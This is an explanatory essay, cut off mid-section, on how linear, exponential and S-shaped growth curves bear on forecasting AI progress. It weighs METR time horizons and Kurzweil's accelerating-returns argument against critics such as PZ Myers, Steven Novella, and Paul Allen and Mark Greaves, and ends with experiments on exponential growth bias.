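# Exponential Growth, Linear Progress and S-Curves in Forecasting AI

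## Exponential, linear and S-shaped growth, and what the dispute is about

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending the curve. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often use it because several measures of what AI systems can do have risen fairly smoothly for years. The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose a quantity was 1 last year and is 2 today. One forecaster expects it to increase by 1 every year, and another expects it to double every year. Both forecasts fit the measurements so far, but for ten years from now the first gives 12 and the second gives 2,048.

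The argument over which forecaster to believe predates today's AI systems. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that most people who think about the future assume progress will continue at its present pace, although that pace keeps rising. He has likewise denied underestimating biology in his forecasts about the brain, saying his critics underestimate exponential growth. Opponents of such forecasts reply that every exponential eventually flattens, or that the curve tracks the wrong thing.

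### Four shapes of growth

In the formulas below, x₀ is the starting value and t is the time that has passed. Linear progress is growth by a constant amount, a, in each equal period:

x(t) = x₀ + a·t

With x₀ = 1 and a = 1, the values run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. If d is the doubling time, meaning the time the quantity takes to double, then

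x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

If the doubling time is one period, the values run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The definition of "exponential" describes this pattern and covers growth at any speed, although in everyday speech the word means "very fast". Savings that earn 7 per cent a year grow exponentially, but they take a little over ten years to double and about as long to double again.

An S-curve, or sigmoid, first accelerates, then slows and levels off. The standard example is the logistic curve, which comes from this growth equation:

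dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

The left side is the speed of growth. Without the bracket, the right side would give plain exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. The bracket is the damping term. It stays close to 1 while x is small compared with K, so that growth at first looks exponential, and it shrinks towards zero as x approaches K. The level K is the ceiling. Solving the equation gives

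x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where m is the time of the inflection point, the moment at which the curve stops accelerating and begins to slow. On a logistic curve this happens at exactly half the ceiling. Other S-curves turn elsewhere: the Gompertz curve, for instance, has its inflection point at about 37 per cent of its ceiling.

The table compares the three shapes. All start at 1, and the logistic curve has the same initial growth rate as the exponential but a ceiling of 100.

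| Period | Linear | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 56.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

Up to period 3, the exponential and logistic values are within about 7 per cent of each other. Ordinary measurement error can hide a gap that small, so early data do not determine the ceiling. By the inflection point, between periods 6 and 7, the exponential curve is already twice as high as the logistic one.

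Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil reported it for the computing speed that a thousand dollars buys: a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Per decade, those rates amount to a tenfold, a 32-fold and a thousandfold increase. He called the pattern "double" exponential growth, and one can write it as x(t) = x₀ · 2^n(t), where n(t), the number of doublings so far, itself grows exponentially. (In plain exponential growth n is just t/d.)

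Hyperbolic growth is more extreme and follows the formula x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/T). If T is 16 years, the quantity doubles at years 8, 12, 14 and 15, and at year 16 the formula has no finite value. No physical quantity can follow this curve all the way to year T. A double exponential, however steep, stays finite at every date.

### Two measures of AI progress

METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate, unless METR states another rate such as 80 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve of each AI system's success rate against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50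 per cent. In May 2026 the longest time horizon was about sixteen hours, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR says that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with the tasks it used.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems. A model scores higher if it does better on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number, but the technology writer Ramez Naam relates the scale to time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Among the models METR has tested, he reports, an increase of about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon.

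Both measures use logistic curves to describe how success depends on a task's difficulty or a model's ability. This can confuse readers, but the curves do not imply that progress over time will level off.

### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

Differences in doubling time compound quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, or growth by a factor of 17 a year. That estimate predates a correction METR made to its method in March. Over two years, the slower rate yields an elevenfold increase and the faster one almost a 300-fold increase.

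Charts of such growth usually have a logarithmic axis, which spaces numbers by their ratio, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula shows why exponential growth becomes a straight line on this axis:

log x(t) = log x₀ + (t/d)·log 2

The right side is a constant plus another constant times t, so its graph against t is a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

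The growth in METR's estimates looks different on an ordinary axis than on a logarithmic one. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. On an ordinary axis 12 centimetres tall, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, GPT-5 sits at 3 centimetres and GPT-4 less than a millimetre above the bottom, so nearly all the growth seems recent. On a logarithmic axis, the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (three doublings, adding three and a half minutes) takes up more room than the rise from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (two doublings, adding nine hours).

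A logarithmic axis also makes uncertainty look smaller. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a thirteenfold range, or almost four doublings, but it appears on the chart as a bar of moderate length.

On a logarithmic axis, linear progress bends towards the horizontal and superexponential growth bends upwards. Kurzweil was looking for a straight line when he plotted 49 twentieth-century calculating machines and computers, but he found an upward curve. A logistic curve starts out straight and begins to flatten before its inflection point. At that point the quantity is growing by its largest amount per period, but its percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its initial value. A slowdown therefore shows earlier on a logarithmic chart than on an ordinary one, if the data are clean enough to show it.

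### Kurzweil's two views of progress

Kurzweil distinguishes the "intuitive linear" view, in which change over the next decades continues at the rate of recent years, from the "historical exponential" view, in which the rate itself grows by a constant factor per period. He argues that the linear view comes easily because an exponential curve is close to a straight line over a short stretch, and recent experience dominates memory. He concludes that people tend to expect too much in the short run, because they leave out necessary details, and too little in the long run, because they overlook exponential growth. In an interview for the Academy of Achievement, he added that people readily agree that technical change is accelerating but don't factor the acceleration into their expectations.

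Kurzweil's standard illustration is a panel discussion at which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a fair estimate at today's rate of progress, but that the work would take only 25 calendar years because the rate doubles every decade. By the same reasoning, he expected the twenty-first century to contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

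Both numbers follow if each doubled rate applies from the start of its decade. The first decade then brings 20 years' worth of progress, the second 40, and the first half of the third another 40, for a total of 100 years' worth in 25 years. The whole century brings 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, 25 years bring about 67 years' worth and the century about 14,800. The choice of method matters little to his point, because both give totals far above those from linear growth.

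The unit of progress is a harder problem, because much of Kurzweil's argument depends on moving from computing speed per dollar, which people can measure, to a "year of progress at today's rate," which they cannot.

### Three questions in one phrase

Kurzweil complains that people underestimate exponentials, and others now make the same complaint about AI. It conflates three questions: whether people misjudge growth even when they know its rule, whether a given trend will continue, and whether growth in the measured quantity means equal growth in what we care about.

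Experimenters can settle whether people misjudge a known rule of growth by stating the rule, asking for the result and comparing the answers with the arithmetic. Kurzweil retells the legend of the emperor who agreed to reward the inventor of chess with one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The emperor knew the rule but failed to see that he would owe about 4 billion grains for the first half of the board and 18 million trillion for the whole board. If most people would make the same mistake, that is a fact about human judgement and gives no reason to expect any real quantity to keep doubling.

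Someone who understands the arithmetic of exponential growth perfectly can still doubt that a trend will continue, because that depends on facts about the world. Kurzweil himself expects each individual technology to reach its limits. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. His long-run exponential consists of stacked S-curves, in which a new technology takes over whenever an old one flattens, so his forecast depends on the successors arriving in time.

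METR reports that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It does not use a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because fitting one to only the early part of the growth can give wildly different ceilings. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, although individual horizons were much less certain. These results are good grounds for confidence in the past slope, but extending it also requires assuming that whatever has driven the growth will persist.

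The dispute is also about how well METR's measure reflects what people want to know. Marcus accepts METR's graph for the sake of argument but objects that succeeding half the time on software tasks is neither reliability nor general intelligence. METR similarly warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. But METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels.

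In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the exponential trend continued for tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. This account comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

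Benchmarks could overstate the length of the tasks that AI can complete or how fast that length is growing. Naam estimates that horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the research tasks that AI agents inside OpenAI complete 80 per cent of the time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant and a doubling took four months, real work would follow the benchmark trend twenty months later. That delay would be compatible with exponential growth. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the length of real tasks that agents can complete is growing much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

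AI is also improving at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that estimated success on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. But a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a forecaster cannot tell from this doubling alone whether the length of tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially.

People who disagree about exponentials are often answering different questions from this set. Naam accepts that METR's benchmark trend is exponential and does not dispute the arithmetic, but he disagrees about what the benchmark represents. Kurzweil and the laureate on his panel may also have been answering different questions. Kurzweil treated "a hundred years" as a linear estimate and converted it to 25 years. That conversion does not answer the laureate if he had already allowed for acceleration, or if he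 thought the problem was hard in a way that trends in computing prices don't capture, and either may have been the case.

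## Kurzweil's argument that critics underestimate exponential growth, and the replies

Kurzweil has defended his view of progress most persistently when discussing the human brain. He expects researchers to reverse-engineer it by about 2030, which means learning enough about how its parts process information to reproduce their functions in a computer. Biologists and neuroscientists have told him that this is much harder than he thinks. Kurzweil answers that the difficulty matters less than they suppose, because the means of dealing with it grow exponentially. Whether his answer succeeds depends on how the effort needed to gain new understanding changes as understanding grows.

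### The argument in five premises

Kurzweil set out the core of the argument in 2001 and filled in the rest in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and in replies to critics. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Technology supplies the tools for making better technology, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns.
2. Single methods flatten, but stacked S-curves keep overall capability growing exponentially.
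3. The law applies above all to information technologies, and brain science has become one, because it now relies on scanners, computers and simulations that improve exponentially.
4. The brain's design is finite and fairly compact, so understanding it takes some fixed multiple of today's means.
5. Means that double regularly reach any fixed multiple after a modest number of doublings, even if the first estimate of that multiple was far too low.

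The claim about doublings is arithmetic, and nobody in the dispute contests it. The critics object to the other four claims, which are about history, technology and biology.

### The Law of Accelerating Returns and stacked S-curves

Kurzweil treats technology as a form of evolution, in which the methods one stage produces help create the next. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design new ones. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, which further speeds its progress.

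He turns this into a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W, which is plain exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds total spending on computing, which also grows exponentially, and assumes that knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending times V. The growth rate of W now rises exponentially, which makes W a double exponential. (The solution he prints simplifies to an exponent in t², which grows more slowly, but his equations do imply a double exponential.) Spending on computing cannot outgrow the economy forever, so the extra acceleration must eventually end, even if the plain exponential growth continues.

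Much of the argument depends on the second equation, which means that a given amount of computing power always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. Kurzweil states this as an assumption of the model, and his critics' main objection amounts to denying that it holds for the brain.

Kurzweil also answers the common objection that exponential growth runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits that reach a new continent. In the 2005 book, part of which the website LifeArchitect reprints in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he accepts that information technology has a ceiling but puts it extremely high. He estimates that the best possible one-kilogram computer that stays cool could perform about 10⁴² calculations per second, about 85 doublings above his estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ for a human brain. With a ceiling that high, the damping term in the logistic equation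 would stay close to 1 for a long time.

Particular methods have much lower limits. Kurzweil lists five that have sustained the growth of computing since 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. He argues that each time engineers saw one approaching its limit, they put more research into finding the next, and that these four transitions have kept the trend going. He expected the sixth method to be three-dimensional circuits, and he named nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing among the technologies under research.

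Kurzweil puts a condition on the claim about successors. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he told the writer Kevin Kelly that a forecaster may extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart only after making sure that methods to support it are available and will not saturate. The rule is sensible and stricter than many of the extrapolations people make in his name. But four handovers are a short record, all from one field, and research pressure explains why people look for a successor but doesn't guarantee that they will find one. The blog Al Fin, in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), complains that Kurzweil seems to expect every future problem to be solved because past ones were.

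### How long a hard task takes when the means keep doubling

Suppose that the means for a task double every τ years. "Means" covers whatever the task consumes, such as computing power, scanner resolution or money. Suppose also that the task becomes feasible once the means reach D times today's level. That happens after t years, where 2^(t/τ) = D, and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the waiting time:

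t = τ · log₂(D)

Now let the forecaster underestimate the difficulty by a factor of a thousand. The true waiting time is

τ · log₂(1,000·D) = τ · log₂(D) + τ · log₂(1,000) ≈ τ · log₂(D) + 10τ

If the means of solving a problem double every year, underestimating its difficulty a thousandfold delays the solution by ten years, and underestimating it a millionfold delays it by twenty. With linear progress, a thousandfold underestimate makes the wait roughly a thousand times as long. This is the strongest part of Kurzweil's case. A critic who shows only that the brain is a thousand times as complicated as Kurzweil assumed has moved his date by about ten doublings.

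Kurzweil makes the same point about hardware. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain. On his curve for computing prices, a thousand dollars buys that much computing around 2023. He adds that an error of several orders of magnitude would shift the date by only a few years. His formula supports this, since the date moves only from 2023 to 2032 if the brain needs a thousand times as much computing. The delay is shorter than ten years because his curve is superexponential.

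Because the forecast depends on the logarithm of D, it is much less sensitive to errors in D than to errors in the doubling time, τ. If D is a million, the task takes about twenty doublings, so a doubling time of two years instead of one adds twenty years to the wait. Errors in D also matter more when doublings are slow. Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about one year for computing power per dollar, but about ten years for the overall rate of technical progress. At the slower pace, underestimating D by a factor of a thousand adds ten doublings, or about a century. His argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that brain science has become an information technology, which is his reason for giving it a doubling time like that of computing.

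The Human Genome Project is Kurzweil's favourite example of a forecast that went wrong because people ignored exponential growth. When the project began, he writes, critics calculated from the sequencing speeds of the day that it would take thousands of years, yet the fifteen-year project finished slightly ahead of schedule. In the usual telling, only 1 per cent of the work was done halfway through, after seven and a half years. A linear forecaster would then have expected the rest to take another 742 years. But seven doublings take 1 per cent past 100 per cent, so the project could finish on time if the completed share doubled about every thirteen and a half months.

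The inference worked because researchers knew the genome's total length, about three billion base pairs (the chemical "letters" of DNA), and each base pair was about as hard to read as any other. The neurologist Steven Novella wrote in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that the last tenth of the genome was as difficult as the first. "One per cent done" therefore accurately measured how much work remained. The same reasoning would apply to the brain only if someone could say what counts as 1 per cent of understanding it.

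### The exchange with PZ Myers

Kurzweil's best-known estimate of the size of the brain's design is based on the genome. It reached a wide audience in August 2010, after he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology. According to a press report, he predicted that researchers would reverse-engineer the brain by 2020 and that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate it. According to the same report, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed with the million-line figure.

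The calculation starts from the premise that the design of the brain is in the genome. Three billion base pairs at two bits each make six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Much of the genome is repetitive, so lossless compression reduces this to about 50 million bytes. About half of that, or 25 million bytes, concerns the brain, which corresponds to a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line. Kurzweil's earlier texts give a range of 30 to 100 million bytes for the whole compressed genome.

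The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the starting premise "utterly false". In his view, the genome holds a collection of molecular tools, along with rules that make cells respond to their surroundings. The brain arises during development through interactions among a few hundred billion cells, and biologists understand only a small part of these interactions. Myers describes the genome as the data and development as the program, so getting from the genome to a brain would require simulating all of development.

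He illustrates the difficulty with proteins that play a role in the brain, such as RHEB. RHEB is a chain of only 184 amino acids, and he reckons Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to about 12 bytes. But it activates one protein complex, inhibits another and helps to control how cells multiply. Biologists could not work this out from the sequence, so they ran experiments in which they changed one protein and measured the effects on others. A simulation would need the same knowledge about every protein involved, and would also need to know the state of the neighbouring cells.

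Kurzweil replied that the press had misreported him on two points. He said he had given two decades, not one, for understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. He had brought up the genome to answer people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code, not to propose deriving the brain from it. He argued that the information in the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment.

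The correction answers much of Myers's first attack, since Kurzweil needn't solve the problem of RHEB first if he doesn't plan to compute a brain from DNA. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers replied that the date had never been his point and raised two other objections. One is that the size of a seed doesn't limit how complex a process can become when later events keep adding information to it. He writes that you can't tell how much information it takes to make an operating system or a computer game by counting the transistors in an Intel chip.

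Information theory supports each of them in part. A fixed procedure cannot produce a result that takes more information to describe than the procedure and everything fed into it. For the brain this means, roughly:

design information ≤ genome + cellular machinery that reads it + input from the surroundings

Kurzweil counts only the first item on the right. He can reasonably leave out some of the input, because an adult's memories are not part of the brain's general design, and he later pointed out that AI systems also acquire information by learning. This somewhat weakens Myers's software example. But Novella shows that input also shapes the design. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, the motor system needs use against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. He says there is no stage at which a brain exists but has not yet interacted with its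 environment.

Even if Kurzweil's low limit on information is correct, it does not settle the date, because the length of a description does not determine how much work it takes to find it. A few lines of code can generate any number of digits of π, but someone who had only the digits, and did not recognise them, could search for a very long time before finding such code. D in the date formula stands for work, which cannot be estimated from the genome's size of 50 million bytes.

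Myers's other objection is that Kurzweil gives no baseline for his exponential: no measure of how much researchers know now, how much they need to know, or how fast they are learning. A penny put in the bank today grows exponentially, but it will not make anyone a millionaire in twenty years. At 7 per cent a year it becomes less than four cents. To reach a million dollars in that time, it would have to double about every nine months. Without numbers for both τ and D, we cannot tell from the word "exponential" which result to expect.

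Novella took a position between Kurzweil and Myers, but ended up closer to Myers. He agreed that information technologies accelerate and that people who expect linear progress turn out to be wrong. He also expected the reverse engineering of the brain to succeed eventually, but would not guess when. However, he complained that Kurzweil picks favourable cases. In speech recognition, a field in which Kurzweil worked, accuracy had shown diminishing returns and the technology had spread much more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. Novella explained that in some problems each further improvement of 1 per cent might be, to use his illustrative figures, ten times as hard as the last. Exponentially better tools can then do no more than keep up with exponentially rising difficulty.

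### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves built a general argument on the same idea in their MIT Technology Review essay *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They disputed Kurzweil's forecast that the singularity, which they defined as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds all human capabilities, would arrive around 2045. They observed that the Law of Accelerating Returns is a statement about past rates of progress, not a physical law, and that laws based on past progress "will work until they don't".

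Allen and Greaves grant that hardware has improved exponentially, but faster hardware only runs today's software faster. They hold that software with human-level intelligence requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition. According to extracts in the argument map *Existential risk from AI*, they doubt this understanding will come on schedule because scientific advances are irregular. Flashes of insight come between long stretches of slow laboratory work, and new theories occasionally force researchers to reconsider what they thought they had settled.

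Allen and Greaves's main reason is what they call the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves write that a computer contains billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas evolution and environment have individually refined every structure and circuit in the brain. The closer researchers look, the more variation they find. The economist Arnold Kling reprints this central passage in *The Complexity Brake* and thinks the same holds for cancer and macroeconomics.

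The brake is easiest to see in a model where research effort doubles every period, as Kurzweil would expect, but the effort needed for each step of understanding can change. If each step takes twice as much effort as the last, researchers complete exactly one step per period even though their effort doubles. The table shows how many steps they complete under three assumptions about the effort each step needs. In every case, the first step takes one unit of effort.

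| Periods | Total effort so far | Steps at constant cost | Steps if each costs 10% more than the last | Steps if each costs twice the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 9.6 | 4 |
| 6 | 63 | 63 | 20.9 | 6 |
| 8 | 255 | 255 | 34.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 48.7 | 10 |

Progress is exponential if every step takes the same effort, as it was with the genome, but linear if each step takes twice as much effort as the last. In the linear case, researchers complete one step per period even though total effort rises a thousandfold. Even a 10 per cent increase in effort per step eventually makes progress linear. It looks nearly exponential for the first few periods, then settles at about seven steps per period. In Novella's illustration, each step takes ten times as much effort as the last, so researchers need 3.3 doublings of effort for every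 step.

The date formula still holds under the complexity brake, but it is much less reassuring. If n steps remain and each takes twice as much work as the last, D is roughly 2ⁿ, so the waiting time τ · log₂(D) is roughly n · τ. A forecaster who overlooks ten steps underestimates the total effort about a thousandfold and predicts the result ten doubling times too early. A thousandfold error causes the same delay as before, but it is now very easy to make. Overlooking a hundred steps makes the forecast a hundred doubling times too early. Kurzweil's argument is reassuring if people may be wrong about the brain by some large factor, but it fails if they may be wrong about how many steps remain and each step multiplies the work.

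Increasing difficulty alone is not enough to produce this result, however. The essayist Gwern quotes an earlier argument by Naam that the difficulty of creating a mind probably rises faster than the mind's intelligence, perhaps with its square or cube, perhaps exponentially. These possibilities imply very different rates of progress. If reaching level N takes effort proportional to N², and effort doubles every year, N still grows exponentially, doubling every two years.

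Naam applied the square law to AI systems that design their successors. He calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. He got this figure by taking the square root of the designer's intelligence, but by the same rule the human team could not have built an AI smarter than itself. If the rule is adjusted so that the team can build the first AI, and every generation has the same time to work, the AI's successor is 1.4 times as intelligent as the AI. Later gains shrink, and the series levels off at four times the team's intelligence. The corrected rule therefore still supports Naam's conclusion that there is no runaway growth, but not his claim that intelligence declines immediately.

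In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb raises a related objection about the goal of matching the brain. He compares neuroscience with astronomy. While engineers went from propeller planes to rockets, astronomers found that the universe was larger than anyone had thought, and its known extent grew faster than the reach of the rockets. Similarly, he argues, the number of transistors on a chip is approaching the number of neurons in the brain, but neuroscientists have meanwhile learned that a neuron does vastly more than a transistor.

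One can add this to the date formula. If the estimated requirement D doubles every σ years while the means double every τ years, the means catch up after

t = log₂(D) / (1/τ − 1/σ)

If the requirement is 1,000 times today's means and the means double every year (τ = 1 year), they will meet a fixed requirement in about ten years. If the requirement itself doubles every two years, they will take about twenty, and if it doubles every year or faster, they will never catch up. But the brain does not become more complicated as people study it; only the estimates of its complexity rise. Past increases show that the early estimates were too low, but not how much further the present one has to rise.

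### Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine a week later, in *Kurzweil responds*. He first complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was adapting, and had cited only the 2001 essay. The extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* include his substantive points.

Kurzweil answers the objection that his law is not a physical one by saying that many scientific laws describe the combined result of many small events. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the gas very precisely. Likewise, he says, single technology projects are unpredictable while the overall price and capacity of computing follow a predictable path. This fairly answers the point about irregular discoveries, because irregular steps can average out to a smooth trend, but it doesn't show that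 the trend must be exponential. The analogy is also imperfect, because nobody has a theory of research projects comparable to physicists' understanding of how molecules move and collide.

Kurzweil thinks that saying exponential trends "work until they don't" confuses a single method with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes did stop shrinking, but by then research pressure was already building for the next method. The historical record supports him on computing. But Allen and Greaves had already accepted the hardware trend and were asking about the understanding of cognition, where he lists no past cases of one method replacing another.

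His third point comes closest to answering the complexity brake. If every structure and circuit in the brain were unique, he argues, the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, which cannot fit into a genome that compresses to tens of millions. He concludes that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must come from repetition. Kurzweil counts about a billion pattern-recognition modules in the cortex and, in the cerebellum, about ten billion copies of a module made up of four types of neuron. Repetition would keep each step from getting harder, because researchers who understand one module already understand a great deal about its copies.

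The arithmetic supports Kurzweil insofar as the genome cannot specify the brain's connections one by one, since twenty-five million bytes come to one bit for every 500,000 connections. But Allen and Greaves had written that evolution and environment both refine the circuits, and the limit does not apply to the environment's contribution. Myers had already objected that cortical neurons share a common form but still differ from one another like snowflakes, in ways that matter and that the genome does not specify. Novella adds that each copy of a module has its own meaningful pattern of links to other regions and to the body. Kurzweil had said that these links are also highly redundant. Anatomists would have to determine how far that is true, and their answer would do more to settle the dispute than any trend in computing.

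Finally, Kurzweil denies that he wants to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He says researchers need to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the functional modules are connected, and can then apply the methods they discover to AI. This is a smaller task than explaining cognition completely, but it is also harder to say when it is complete, since Novella had noted that "basic" principles are so vague that Kurzweil could claim success at almost any point, perhaps even in 2010.

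### What each side would have to establish

To justify his date, Kurzweil has to show that the tools for studying the brain are improving faster than the work of understanding it gets harder with each step. Better scanners and faster computers show only that the tools are improving. His own texts offer a start on measuring progress in understanding. He reported effective models of several dozen brain regions in 2005, and in 2006 he put the total number of regions at several hundred. If the models covered about a tenth of the regions, the work was a little over three doublings from complete. This is the kind of baseline Myers said was missing, but it works only if the regions are about equally difficult, which Novella gives a reason to doubt. Researchers have made the most progress in areas such as the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a literal grid that corresponds to the field of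 view. In regions that handle abstract thought, nobody can yet explain how a pattern of connections represents a word.

Allen and Greaves have to show that each step takes more effort than the last by a roughly constant factor, all the way to the goal. Growing specialisation is evidence that the effort rises, but not of how fast, and a theory that unifies many facts can reduce it again. One of Kling's readers pointed out that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, though another replied that Newton had uncovered complexity that no one knew was there. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's essay into numbered steps and concludes that the essay's claims about the speed of progress remain open. Judging them would require comparable measures of what brain science and AI have achieved and how fast. Even if progress is slow and the goal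 distant, that does not show that the goal won't be reached by a particular date.

Kurzweil notes in his 2001 model that innovations in computing tend to multiply one another's effects. Suppose that each innovation multiplies the power of research tools by g, and that the next innovation takes h times as much work as the last. His remark suggests measuring both g and h, because innovations come faster and faster if g is larger, and more and more slowly if h is larger. If the two are equal, innovations arrive at regular intervals, so progress is linear when measured by the number of innovations and exponential when measured by the power of the tools.

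Allen and Greaves's argument also depends on the premise that human-level AI requires a deep understanding of cognition. According to AI Impacts, they considered two other routes, duplicating a brain and building an equivalent from scratch, and thought both unlikely by 2045. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), Lincoln Cannon objected that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves answer that a scan shows the parts of a brain but not how they behave. Kurzweil's emphasis on understanding neurons and modules suggests that he largely agrees.

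AI built from scratch has been the more serious challenge to Allen and Greaves. In a letter to the magazine *Commentary*, Kurzweil described a Google team that built a translation system for English and Arabic from large sets of parallel texts, although nobody on the team spoke Arabic. Today's AI systems also learn from data, and in METR's tests they complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. Their developers did not first need the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. These systems may still fall short of what Allen and Greaves meant by human-level intelligence. If a complexity brake applies to such systems, it would have to come from AI research itself becoming harder, which Allen and Greaves also expected.

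Kurzweil's letter to *Commentary* also accuses his critic there, whom he calls Mr. Shapiro, of "linear thinking". The charge fits the people who expected the genome project to last thousands of years much better than it fits the critics of his brain forecasts. Novella accepts that many technologies grow exponentially, Allen and Greaves accept it for computer hardware, and Myers's penny example shows that he understands compound growth. They reject Kurzweil's date because they doubt that each further piece of knowledge about the brain will be as easy to gain as the last.

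## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Kurzweil's complaint about linear thinking is partly a claim about human judgement, which psychologists and economists have tested in experiments since the 1970s. They use the term exponential growth bias for underestimating how large an exponentially growing quantity will become.

### Extending a series of numbers

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first such experiment in 1975. Participants in this line of research saw five yearly values, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and extended the series. Each value is about 2.72 times the one before, so the value five years after the last one shown is about 22,000. According to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 per cent of participants in the 1975 study gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

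Wagenaar and Sagaria described the error with a simple model. If the true growth factor per step is e^b, people continue the series with the factor

k · e^(βb)

where k is their general readiness to name large numbers and β is the share of the exponent they take into account. As Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report, k was 1 or slightly more and β was usually below 0.2. With k at 1 and β at 0.2, a person multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and arrives at about 400 instead of 22,000.

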